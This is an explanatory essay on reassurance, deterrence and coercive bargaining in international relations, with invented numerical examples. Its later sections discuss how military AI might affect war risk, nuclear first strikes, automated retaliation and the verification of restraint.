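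A government can seldom be sure which kind of rival it faces, so Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if it guesses wrong. The losses below are invented to illustrate his reasoning. The mixed policy combines a firm defense of vital interests with a real willingness to consider the rival's.

| Policy | Loss if the rival is frightened | Loss if the rival is ambitious |
|---|---|---|
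| Concede | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 2 | 4 |
| Stand firm | 6 | 2 |

With these numbers, conceding is best if the chance that the rival is ambitious is below 25 percent, and standing firm is best if it is above 67 percent. In between, the mixed policy has the smallest expected loss, although it is never the best policy for a government that knows whether its rival is ambitious. Jervis admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to carry out such a policy.

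MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's work, lists other conditions that affect the risk of conceding. The risk is higher when the rival is strong, because a strong state is more likely to think its threats won the concession. It is also higher when the concession makes the rival stronger. For example, *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) notes that Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications when it gave up the Sudetenland in 1938. But some aggressors, such as Germany under Wilhelm II, don't think of themselves as aggressors, and conciliation may be safer with them than firmness.

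Jervis suspects that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who mean no harm tend to assume that everyone else knows it. As American troops advanced toward the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because it understood that the United States was not a threat. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

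Leaders also overlook conciliatory acts. American officials drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's agreement to the 1955 treaty on Austria or its withdrawal of troops from Finland. A state may therefore give up something of value and get little trust in return, so reassurance takes larger concessions than the models below suggest.

Growing hostility doesn't by itself show that misunderstanding is the cause. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly severe threats and actions before Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks these mainly revealed an existing conflict over China, which better reassurance would not have removed.

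### When a concession is informative

A government can't reassure a rival, or prove its resolve, just by stating its intentions. Jervis mentions a British cabinet of the 1870s that might have worried less about Russia if it could have read the Tsar's telegrams to his ambassador. But if the Tsar had known the British were reading his telegrams, he could have used them to deceive.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines concessions that require a real sacrifice. A concession is informative only if a state planning to attack would be less willing to make it than a peaceful one. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. He applies the model to the concessions of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader.

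Suppose a state can give up a weapon, and that being trusted by its rival is worth 6. A peaceful state that gives up the weapon loses protection worth 2, while an aggressive state loses its means of attack, worth 9. The peaceful state therefore gains 4 overall by giving up the weapon, while the aggressive state would end up 3 worse off and so keeps it. A rival that sees the state give up the weapon can conclude that the state is peaceful.

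For this to work, the value of trust has to lie between what the two kinds of state would lose by giving up the weapon. If trust were worth 10, the aggressive state would give up the weapon too, and the rival would learn nothing. The rival would also learn nothing from a gesture that either kind of state could make at a loss of only 1.

Now suppose the weapon also brings influence worth 5, because other states defer to whoever has it. The weapon could be a missile, or a lead in advanced AI might play the same role. The peaceful state would now lose 7 by giving it up, which is more than trust is worth, so it keeps the weapon. The aggressive state would lose 14, so it keeps the weapon too. Since both act the same way, the rival can't tell them apart and remains suspicious. If trust were worth 8, the peaceful state would give up the weapon and come out ahead by 1, but it would lose the influence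 worth 5.

This numerical example illustrates the claim that reassuring a rival reduces a state's influence, but the result depends on the same weapon providing both influence and the means of attack. In the first version of the example, the peaceful state reassured its rival without losing any influence. A state with several weapons could perhaps give up one that frightens its rival but brings little influence. So the strict claim that reassurance must reduce influence is false in theory, as is the strict claim that changing the status quo must add to war risk.

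A state may also be able to give up only part of the weapon. If its loss is proportional to the share it gives up, the peaceful state would lose 3.5 by giving up half of a stock of missiles, and the aggressive state would lose 7. With trust worth 6, only the peaceful state would do it, and it would keep half its influence. It could give up as little as just over three sevenths of the stock, but an aggressive state would copy any smaller reduction. The calculation assumes that half the missiles are half as useful for an attack. If half were enough to win a war, an aggressive state would lose very little by giving up the other half, and the rival would have no reason to be reassured.

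A concession can also reassure a rival without proving that the state is peaceful. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state is peaceful, and needs to be two-thirds sure before it will disarm, as in the Stag Hunt example. If every peaceful state would make the concession but only one in four aggressive states would, the rival's estimate should rise to 80 percent. If four in five aggressive states would make it, the estimate rises only to 56 percent, and the rival stays armed. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory tests that strongly support the direction of the effects in Kydd's model.

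### Why resolve is easier to prove

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state will generally find it harder to prove it is peaceful than to prove it is willing to fight. Yoder doubts that a peaceful state can usually find a concession of the right size, though Kydd's result might suggest it can.

Honest states often lose less by showing resolve than states that are bluffing. A leader who publicly promises to fight will look weak or incompetent if he backs down, but a leader who really will fight never expects to break the promise. Sending more troops does cost money, but the troops are useful if there is a war.

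Most ways of proving peaceful intentions leave even a sincere state worse off in some way. A state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to everyone else. It could publicly promise not to attack, but some experiments suggest that domestic audiences are less willing to punish leaders for breaking promises to a rival than for failing to carry out threats. Buying only defensive weapons costs a peaceful state nothing extra if those weapons are also the most efficient. But many aggressive states would then buy them too, so a rival learns little from the choice.

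A resolute state therefore shows its resolve mainly by making war harder to avoid, as in Fearon's account of signals, while a peaceful state tends to show its intentions by giving up some security. This helps explain why a government that cares about both influence and peace might still choose to look tough.

Yoder thinks rising states find it especially hard to convince others that their intentions are peaceful. An aggressive state that expects to be stronger in ten years has a strong reason to cooperate now, so that others let it grow. In the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that an ambitious China might have behaved the same way. In terms of the last example, four in five aggressive states might make the concession. A rising state could more easily convince others that it was resolute, because it will be even more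 willing to fight once it is stronger.

A rival may also be unable to tell which issue motivates a state's behavior. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity, which matters little to the United States, or a desire to control trade routes, which matters a great deal. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarreled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere. The two countries' broader goals were largely compatible, but British leaders could not have inferred this from the quarrels.

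Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. A declining state could apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, which reduces what an aggressive state can gain by pretending to be peaceful. He also acknowledges that how often states can find a believable signal that requires little sacrifice is an empirical question. His evidence comes mostly from the kinds of signals that other scholars have identified, so it doesn't show how often reassurance fails in practice.

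### The promise attached to a threat

In the models discussed so far, the reassuring state wants to appear harmless, whereas a state using coercive assurance wants the target to believe that it will do harm if defied, but not otherwise.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that threats are useful more often than assurances. A threat can usually win a state a better deal within the bargaining range. Assurances are needed only when war would otherwise occur, either because compromises are worth too little to the two sides or because power is shifting. Finland's refusal to concede its islands in 1939 fits the second condition. Yoder, summarizing formal work on this question, writes that a state gives such an assurance when it would rather lower the minimum it will accept than fight. The assurance reduces the state's bargaining power, but the alternative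 is war.

Pauly thinks assurances matter much more often. By his account, American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, partly, he argues, because targets expect punishment even if they comply. He calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable can make its promise of restraint less believable.

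A threat can become more believable and still fail if the target also comes to expect punishment after complying. Suppose the target would lose 10 from being punished and 3 from complying. Let t be the chance of punishment if it defies the threat and a the chance if it complies. It should comply if 3 + 10a is less than 10t, that is, if t exceeds a by more than 0.3. With t at 0.6 and a at 0.1, the target complies. If the coercing state then mobilizes its army, t might rise to 0.9. But if the target thinks the army is coming anyway, a might rise to 0.7. The gap then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the target defies the threat.

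Pauly gives several reasons why *a* might be high. The coercing state may have already decided on war and be negotiating for show. It may have several demands but only one set of punishments, so giving way on one brings no relief. It may also have partners who want more than it does. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of Fort William Henry and agreed to let the British garrison leave, but France's Native allies attacked the retreating column because they felt cheated of their plunder. Finally, a concession can reveal something that makes the coercing state angrier or more demanding.

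Iraq in the 1990s shows how a threat can fail in this way. Iraq destroyed its weapons programs after the Gulf War and admitted inspectors, but did not fully disclose its past work. Its leaders came to believe that the United States would never allow the sanctions to end. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If he was right, cooperating with the inspectors gained him nothing.

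American and British officials shared intelligence with Libya about its nuclear purchases, so that Muammar Qaddafi would know that confessing would reveal little. He gave up the nuclear program in 2003. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped to overthrow him, which must have made promises to states that disarm harder for others to believe.

Separating demands can make an assurance more believable, but it also reduces a state's leverage on other issues. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration made clear that it was negotiating about the nuclear program, not about missiles or foreign policy. This made it easier for Iran to see what a concession would bring and gave Washington more influence on the nuclear issue, but Washington could not use the same sanctions relief to obtain anything else.

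Pauly's detailed evidence comes from four disputes over nuclear programs, where targets may be unusually afraid of disarming. Fear can also sometimes work without much reassurance. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, although no one had tried to reassure it. Pauly notes that this concession was only partial, but he accepts that targets will take larger risks with an uncertain promise when the threatened punishment is worse. In the example above, if the harm from punishment were 20 instead of 10, a gap of only 0.15 would make the target comply.

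The strength behind a powerful state's threats also leaves it free to punish a target that has complied. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a reputation for restraint can offset this problem, a claim that later experiments can help test. If they are right, past restraint increases a state's influence by making its future threats more likely to succeed.

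### Allies who fear too little help or too much

Allies need a different promise. Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), describes two fears that push them toward opposite policies. Abandonment means an ally leaves the alliance or fails to help when needed. Entrapment means an ally drags its partner into a war over interests the partner doesn't fully share.

A firm promise makes an ally less likely to look for another partner, but may encourage it to take risks because it expects help. A vague promise keeps the ally cautious but leaves it wondering whether to make its own arrangements. In July 1914, Germany gave Austria-Hungary firm support against Serbia, partly because it feared losing its only dependable great-power ally. This encouraged Austria-Hungary to go to war with Serbia, which led to a general war.

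A state's efforts to reassure an ally also affect its rival. Taking a hard line with the rival will make an ally that fears abandonment feel safer, but it may frighten the rival into responding as the spiral model predicts. Seeking better relations with the rival reduces the danger of entrapment, but the ally may suspect a deal at its expense. The missile decision of the 1970s and 1980s involved both fears. West European governments worried about decoupling, a form of abandonment, while many of their citizens worried that the new missiles would draw them into a superpower war.

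Snyder's analysis suggests that reassuring an ally can reduce the guarantor's influence, because a state that has promised its help unconditionally can no longer threaten to withhold it. The ally then has less reason to listen to advice or pay its share. But an ally that depends on the promise may also accept limits in return. West Germany, the earlier example of reassurance that seemed not to reduce Washington's influence, accepted such a limit by going without nuclear weapons. The effect on influence depends on whether the guarantor attaches conditions and whether the ally could find protection elsewhere.

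### Giving weaker states a voice

In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argues that a state can preserve its influence by limiting its own power, which he calls strategic restraint. In his account, a state that has just won a major war could dominate the others, but might choose restraint because its advantage won't last and ruling by force takes a lot of resources. If it accepts rules and gives weaker states a voice in joint institutions, they have less reason to fear domination or abandonment. In return, they accept its leadership and help maintain an order that may survive its decline.

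Suppose a leading state could get 10 units of influence a year by dominating others for five years, but only 2 a year for the next fifteen, once the others had recovered and organized against it. The total would be 80. If it settled for 6 a year and the others accepted this for all twenty years, it would get 120. It would have less influence at first and more later. A leader who cared mainly about the first five years would still choose domination.

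The argument requires the institutions to impose real limits on the leading state. If that state can ignore them whenever it likes, weaker states have little reason to feel reassured, so it has to give up some freedom of action to reassure them. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such limits more believable, because other governments can observe their debates and lobby their officials.

His main example of success is the order that the United States built with Western Europe and Japan after 1945. It is hard to know how much of their consent came from American restraint, since they also needed protection from the Soviet Union and might have accepted a more domineering ally. The same restraint would probably have won less consent from Moscow, which did not want to join that order. Strategic restraint therefore best answers the claim about reassurance when weaker states already want much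 of what the leading state offers.

### Kissinger's objection

In *A World Restored* (1957), his study of the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, Henry Kissinger warned that when a group of powers cares above all about avoiding war, the international system is "at the mercy of the most ruthless member". A state that knows the others will give up almost anything to avoid fighting can keep raising its demands. In the bargaining models, those others are states whose cost of war is very high and known to everyone.

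Kissinger thought reassurance could work under some conditions. He admired the peacemakers of 1815 for treating defeated France moderately, so that it had reason to accept the new order. In his view, this moderation succeeded because the powers broadly agreed on what was legitimate and because a balance of force backed the agreement. He distinguished such an order from one that contains what he called a revolutionary power. This is a state that feels so threatened by the existing order that no assurance or concession can satisfy it, because it would feel secure only if the others were helpless.

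The historian Paul Schroeder argued in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992) that there was no real balance in 1815, because Britain and Russia were much stronger than the rest. He thought peace depended instead on shared rules and on the restraint of these two powers. If he was right, the case that Kissinger used to argue for a balance of force also supports something close to Ikenberry's argument.

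Jervis's work suggests another reply, although he was not writing about Kissinger's book. To follow Kissinger's warning, a government must first decide which states are ruthless, and if it wrongly treats a frightened state as a revolutionary one, it may create the enemy it feared. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Its leaders had concluded that misunderstanding helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis agrees that this was a disaster, but he doesn't think firmness would have kept the peace, because Hitler would have fought anyway. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought earlier and on better terms. In this case Kissinger's warning is a good argument against concessions, but it doesn't show that threats could have preserved both peace and influence.

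When states have second-strike forces, even a ruthless leader who wants to survive has to avoid all-out nuclear war, so a state that puts avoiding such a war first is no longer unusually easy to pressure. Kissinger's point then applies mainly to smaller disputes, where a state can make a series of demands that are each too minor to justify the risk of nuclear war.

### When reassurance adds to influence

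In the weapon example, the influence worth 5 was fixed, but rivals usually respond to a weapon that worries them. If keeping it leads others to arm or form an alliance, its influence might fall from 5 to 1. The peaceful state would then lose 3 by giving it up, less than the 6 it gains from being trusted, while an aggressive state would still lose 10. The peaceful state should therefore value the weapon's influence by how much would remain after others had responded. Jervis notes that Bismarck had trouble getting other powers to help him preserve the status quo after 1871 because his earlier wars had made them distrust him. A state in that position may need to be trusted to have influence.

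A state can also gain influence on one issue by admitting that it cares less about another. Yoder describes a model by Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. If a state says that only one of them is worth a fight, it loses its chance of winning the other, which makes its claim more believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. This ceded influence only where the United States had little to lose, and it made the American commitment to Berlin more convincing.

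Other states can exploit reassurance, however. Jervis warns that if others believe a state has no choice but to cooperate, they can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gives them more. Charles de Gaulle did this by threatening to break up the Common Market. A state that wants to keep its influence therefore needs to be able to withdraw its cooperation, but that ability makes its restraint less reassuring, since a rival has to worry that the state will use it.

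Some reassurance avoids most of this difficulty because it removes only the fear of immediate attack. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also told Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States. Kennedy therefore had no reason to strike first in self-defense. The message may have weakened any Soviet bluff about winning a war, but it did not reduce the Soviet arsenal.

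Jervis also suggests using inspections and dividing a large agreement into small steps. Each side can then check what the other has done before it gives up anything more, and neither gains much by cheating once. If its rival cheats, a state can stop after losing only a little influence. This works less well when the important concession can't be divided, or when a state that cheats once gains a lasting advantage.

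## Arguments about how AI changes the trade-off

AI could change most of the variables in models of bargaining and reassurance, including how much a war would harm each side, how much each side knows about the other and how easily a crisis escalates. There is little evidence yet from real armed forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon until 2024, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. The debate therefore relies mostly on reasoning, and a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

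### Cheaper wars and better information

In the bargaining example, war cost the challenger 0.2, and the challenger knew only that the rival's cost was between 0 and 0.4. Its best demand was 0.60, with a 25 percent chance of war. If drones and automated targeting spare many of the challenger's soldiers and its cost falls to 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to the challenger instead of 0.3. It then has less to lose if the rival fights, so its best demand rises to 0.65 and the chance of war to 37.5 percent.

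Better intelligence has a different effect. If AI analysis of satellite images and intercepted messages showed that the rival's cost was between 0.1 and 0.3, the challenger could demand 0.60 with no risk of war, because any rival in that range would accept. Asking for more would not be worth the added risk. Even if the challenger learned only whether the cost was above or below 0.2, it would demand 0.70 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, and the rival would accept either way.

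The same method gives the results of several other changes that AI might bring.

| What AI changes | Best demand | Chance of war | Challenger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 25% | 0.525 |
| Challenger's cost falls to 0.1 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| Rival's possible cost falls to 0–0.2 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| Both of these costs fall | 0.55 | 25% | 0.513 |
| Intelligence narrows rival's cost to 0.1–0.3 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.600 |
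| Challenger's chance of winning rises to 0.6, and both know it | 0.70 | 25% | 0.625 |
| The same rise, but the rival doesn't believe it | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |

In the example, which simplifies Fearon's bargaining model, lower losses from fighting make war more likely when only the challenger benefits. If both sides benefit equally, the chance of war stays at 25 percent and the challenger gets less. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon guesses that advanced AI will favor defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors will expose them. The first state to exploit a new technology may still gain from it, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

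In the last two rows of the table, an advantage that the rival can see brings the challenger more influence at the same risk, but if the rival doesn't believe in it, the challenger gets less and war is more likely. A challenger that only imagines it has this hidden advantage will also demand 0.65 and run a 37.5 percent risk. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can do.

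Some writers hope that AI will reduce uncertainty. Sarah Kreps suggests in the same collection that mature AGI (artificial general intelligence) could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, agrees that better inferences about a rival's capabilities and intentions would help deterrence, provided the algorithms are reliable.

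Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether AI forecasts about war are accurate. If a general tosses a coin to choose his line of attack, nobody can predict the choice until he gives the order. There are also hardly any real cases to test forecasts about wars against, so a government could not easily distinguish a better forecast from a misleading one. Suppose a system reports that the rival's cost is between 0.2 and 0.4 when it has no new information. The challenger then demands 0.70, expecting no war, but the actual risk of war is 50 percent. Its average payoff is 0.500, lower than if it had never used the system.

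AI may also make leaders less sure of their own forces. Fearon points out that better hacking tools make every commander wonder whether an enemy is already inside his systems. He thinks this doubt could be "a mild force for peace" if it affects both sides about equally, because complex operations become riskier to start. In the example, if these doubts raised the challenger's expected cost of war to 0.3, its best demand would fall to 0.55 and the chance of war to 12.5 percent. But a state that could clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its rival's would have more reason to attack.

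### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Making conventional fighting cheaper matters less against a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the far richer United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

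Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar argument in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over the issues that matter most to Russia. They argued that if AI let one state escape nuclear retaliation, this kind of limit on its influence would largely disappear.

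A state could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. AI might help with each of these:

- **Submarines:** Algorithms could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, while underwater drones keep watch at narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.
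- **Mobile launchers:** Intelligence agencies collect more images than their analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of the launchers could shrink the area in which one might be hiding, and the attacker would then need fewer warheads to bombard that area.
- **Missile defense:** AI could predict trajectories and help distinguish real warheads from decoys.
- **Command systems:** AI-assisted hacking might disable early warning or delay an order to retaliate, which would give the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

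Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that these methods would make a strike reliable. Seawater blocks most radar signals, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender can also use cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or playing recordings of a submarine underwater. Horowitz adds that finding a launcher isn't enough, since it may have moved by the time a missile arrives.

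The attacker also has to succeed against nearly every target at once. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 percent for each launcher. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one hidden flaw in the software could make many attacks fail together.

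Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know beforehand how likely an attack on all of another country's nuclear forces was to succeed, because a state can't rehearse one. Winter-Levy notes that even testing malware on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. If a leader did become confident that the attack would work, the rival could still hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities, where missile defenses would be useless. Cutting London's communications with British submarines would not guarantee an attacker's safety either, because the submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed.

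This is a strong case against the idea that an AI lead would let one nuclear power dominate another. It is weakest on hacking, which Winter-Levy calls the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems and the hardest to assess. The argument also depends on the rival having time to respond. According to a study that Winter-Levy cites, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s than most people realize, because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States still could not have destroyed all the submarines, but very rapid progress in AI might leave a rival further behind.

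An improvement that falls well short of a splendid first strike could also be dangerous. In the earlier example of surprise attack, a leader who expected to lose 100 in a nuclear war, whoever started it, had no reason to strike first. If AI cut his expected loss from striking first to 80, he would do better to strike if he thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 80 percent. He would hardly think so in peacetime, but he might in a severe crisis, particularly if he knew that his rival feared an attack from him. Fearon likewise considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

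Some of the countermeasures are dangerous too. Fearon mentions that a state afraid of losing contact with its missiles could program them before launch to need no further instructions. Nuclear weapons hidden in foreign cities would keep retaliation possible, but an accident or a discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent. AI can therefore raise war risk while leaving the balance of influence between nuclear states roughly unchanged.

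Governments may act before anyone knows whether the technology works. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel it has to attack first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. This is the preventive war problem from the bargaining models, and it also underlies proposals to threaten AI projects with sabotage. If governments accept Fearon's argument, the danger is smaller, because a state that trusts its second strike has less to fear from a rival's lead in AI.

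### Speed and accidents

A state may also lose control of a war that neither side wants to escalate. Horowitz describes a scenario in which armies adopt AI to decide and act faster than their opponents, and leaders begin to fear losing a conventional war before they have had time to think about nuclear weapons. The leaders then prepare to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. People under time pressure also rely more on quick intuition than on careful thought.

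Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), writing for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, show that AI could have such effects even if governments keep it out of their nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted cyberattack on one of these satellites, intended to help in a conventional battle, could look like the start of an attack on a country's nuclear deterrent. A program that recommends action without an explanation may also bias a commander toward acting.

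The best-known cautionary example is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a more sophisticated system too much. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a set of instruments. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

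Someone needs to question the alarms of even an accurate warning system, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 percent. An officer who remembers only the 99 percent figure could make a terrible mistake by treating the alarm as near-certain proof of an attack.

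Horowitz predicts that states less confident in their second-strike forces will use AI in more dangerous ways. Suppose automatic retaliation adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance of accidental war but removes any chance that a rival will attempt a disarming strike. A government that thinks both wars would be equally bad should then automate if it puts the yearly chance of a disarming strike at 1 percent, but not at 0.01 percent. Differences in confidence could explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted.

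The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so it may depend more on nuclear weapons even if it trusts its second strike. Horowitz offers another explanation, that autocrats often distrust their own officers and may prefer machines that can't disobey. Since Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, it's hard to tell from their behavior which explanation is right.

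If Horowitz is right, a state that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines gives the rival a reason to automate. The first state may gain some leverage, but it would also be the likely target of an accidental launch. Leaving the rival's second-strike forces alone would then reassure the rival and also protect the first state.

Horowitz takes the opposing case seriously. Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide and may help them identify a false alarm. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders usually want to keep control over nuclear use. He therefore expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore it when it could have caught a false warning. In the American Civil War, Union generals were similarly slow to adopt repeating rifles that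 already worked. Experience should eventually teach people how much to trust a system, although a nuclear force can't gain much experience of real attacks.

Faster fighting could also make a war safer by ending it sooner. In Schram's model, where nuclear risk grows with the length of a war, an evenly matched conflict had about a 9 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If AI doubled the rate at which such wars end, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. If it instead doubled the rate of nuclear accidents during the war, the chance would rise to about 17 percent, and if it doubled both, the chance would stay at 9 percent. Those who argue that speed is dangerous therefore need to show that AI would increase the rate of accidents more than the rate at which wars end.

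The effect on a state's choices depends on whether its leaders know about the danger. In the example based on Powell's work, a challenger switched from a large attack to a small one when the risks of disaster doubled. A challenger that didn't know the risks had doubled would still choose the large attack, and would run an 8 percent risk while expecting 4 percent. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, points to two biases that make such ignorance likely. Leaders overestimate their own control, and they imagine their adversaries are more disciplined and better coordinated than those adversaries really are.

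In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), Johnson rejects the usual reading of the paradox. He thinks a nuclear stalemate doesn't reliably keep small wars from escalating, and that the speed and complexity of AI-enabled weapons add to the danger. He illustrates this with two fictional crises over Taiwan that lead to nuclear use nobody intended. The stories show how such a war could happen but not how likely it is, and Johnson says he means them to test assumptions, not to predict the future. If he is right, small acts of pressure are more likely to lead to war than the states behind them think.

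### Threats that no one can call off

Some theorists see a possible advantage in giving up control. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is hard to believe, because retaliation can no longer save anyone and a surviving leader might decide against it. Delegating retaliation to a machine removes that decision. A rival that knows the machine will certainly respond has no reason to attack in the hope that the leader will hold back. Johnson traces this argument to Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would act automatically.

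The nearest real example of a doomsday machine is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. Accounts of it differ, but in most of them, according to Horowitz, the system would check for a reply from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If it received none, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to transmit the order. On those accounts, officers still had some part in the process, so the system may not have been fully automatic.

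The threat is believable because leaders can't cancel the retaliation, but this also means they can't stop it after a false alarm. An enemy might disable the machine with a cyberattack or corrupt its data, and a third party might trick it into firing. Suppose the machine cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If it also adds a 1 percent yearly chance of accidental war, the total risk falls to 1.5 percent and the machine is worth having. If it adds a 2 percent chance, the total rises to 2.5 percent. No government could safely measure the accident rate.

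Johnson concludes that the risks of this kind of brinkmanship rule out any likely bargaining benefit. He also argues on moral grounds that a machine can't be the proper authority that just war theory requires for a decision to fight. He acknowledges one possible advantage of a danger outside both leaders' control. It is less of a test of their courage, so either might find it easier to back down without losing face.

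Johnson's conclusion is a judgment about probabilities that nobody knows, and he admits that his argument is mostly deductive. The argument is most convincing for a state with a secure second strike, because its rivals already expect retaliation. A black box would add little credibility and create a new source of accidents. A state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first minutes of an attack has more to gain from a black box, so Johnson's advice is least likely to persuade the governments that Horowitz worries about most.

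The case for automation is also weaker for a state that wants to change the status quo. A machine built to deter does nothing unless someone attacks or it malfunctions, whereas one built to compel has to put pressure on a rival that is staying where it is. In the version that Johnson quotes from Schelling, the device might start a war on any given day until the rival complies. With a daily chance of 0.1 percent, the total risk would be about 3 percent after a month and 16 percent after six months, even if the machine worked perfectly. Delegation could therefore increase the state's influence only by adding to its risk of war.

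Lonergan raises a related difficulty with coercive assurance. If a government has handed a decision to a machine and can't easily take it back, the target may doubt that compliance will stop the punishment. Very fast weapons create the same problem if the attack is over before anyone can halt it. In the earlier example, the target complied only if defiance raised the chance of punishment by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose automation makes punishment certain after defiance, but the target thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the machine will attack even if it complies. Defiance then raises the chance of punishment by only 25 points, so the target defies the threat.

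### Restraint that others can't see

A rival finds it harder to check a state's restraint when the weapon is software. In the reassurance example, an aggressive state kept its weapon because the means of attack was worth 9 to it, while trust was worth only 6. But a state can delete a program in front of inspectors and install a copy the next day. If an aggressive state would therefore lose only 1 by deleting the program, it would make the same concession as a peaceful state, and the rival could not tell which kind it faced.

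Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspection is a poor remedy. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors would have to see a lot of secret military and commercial work to be sure a state was keeping its promises. A state could reassure its rival through inspection only by revealing information that helps the rival compete, which supports the claim that reassurance reduces influence.

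Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI look different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. A group of leading states and companies would enforce the standards, and companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. This would reveal less than full inspections would. But a state that wanted to cheat could still run military software on civilian machines, so the markings would mainly reassure people about systems that their owners were willing to declare.

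Horowitz considers smaller measures. Nuclear states could promise to keep a person in control of any launch, or tell each other about accidents involving autonomous weapons, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do for incidents at sea. He thinks states with insecure second-strike forces may be less willing to promise human control. A state with secure forces would give up very little influence by making that promise, but its rival could not easily check it. Sharing information about accidents would still leave some uncertainty, because nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Horowitz also warns that any of these measures might reveal a state's capabilities or help its rivals make their own AI more effective.

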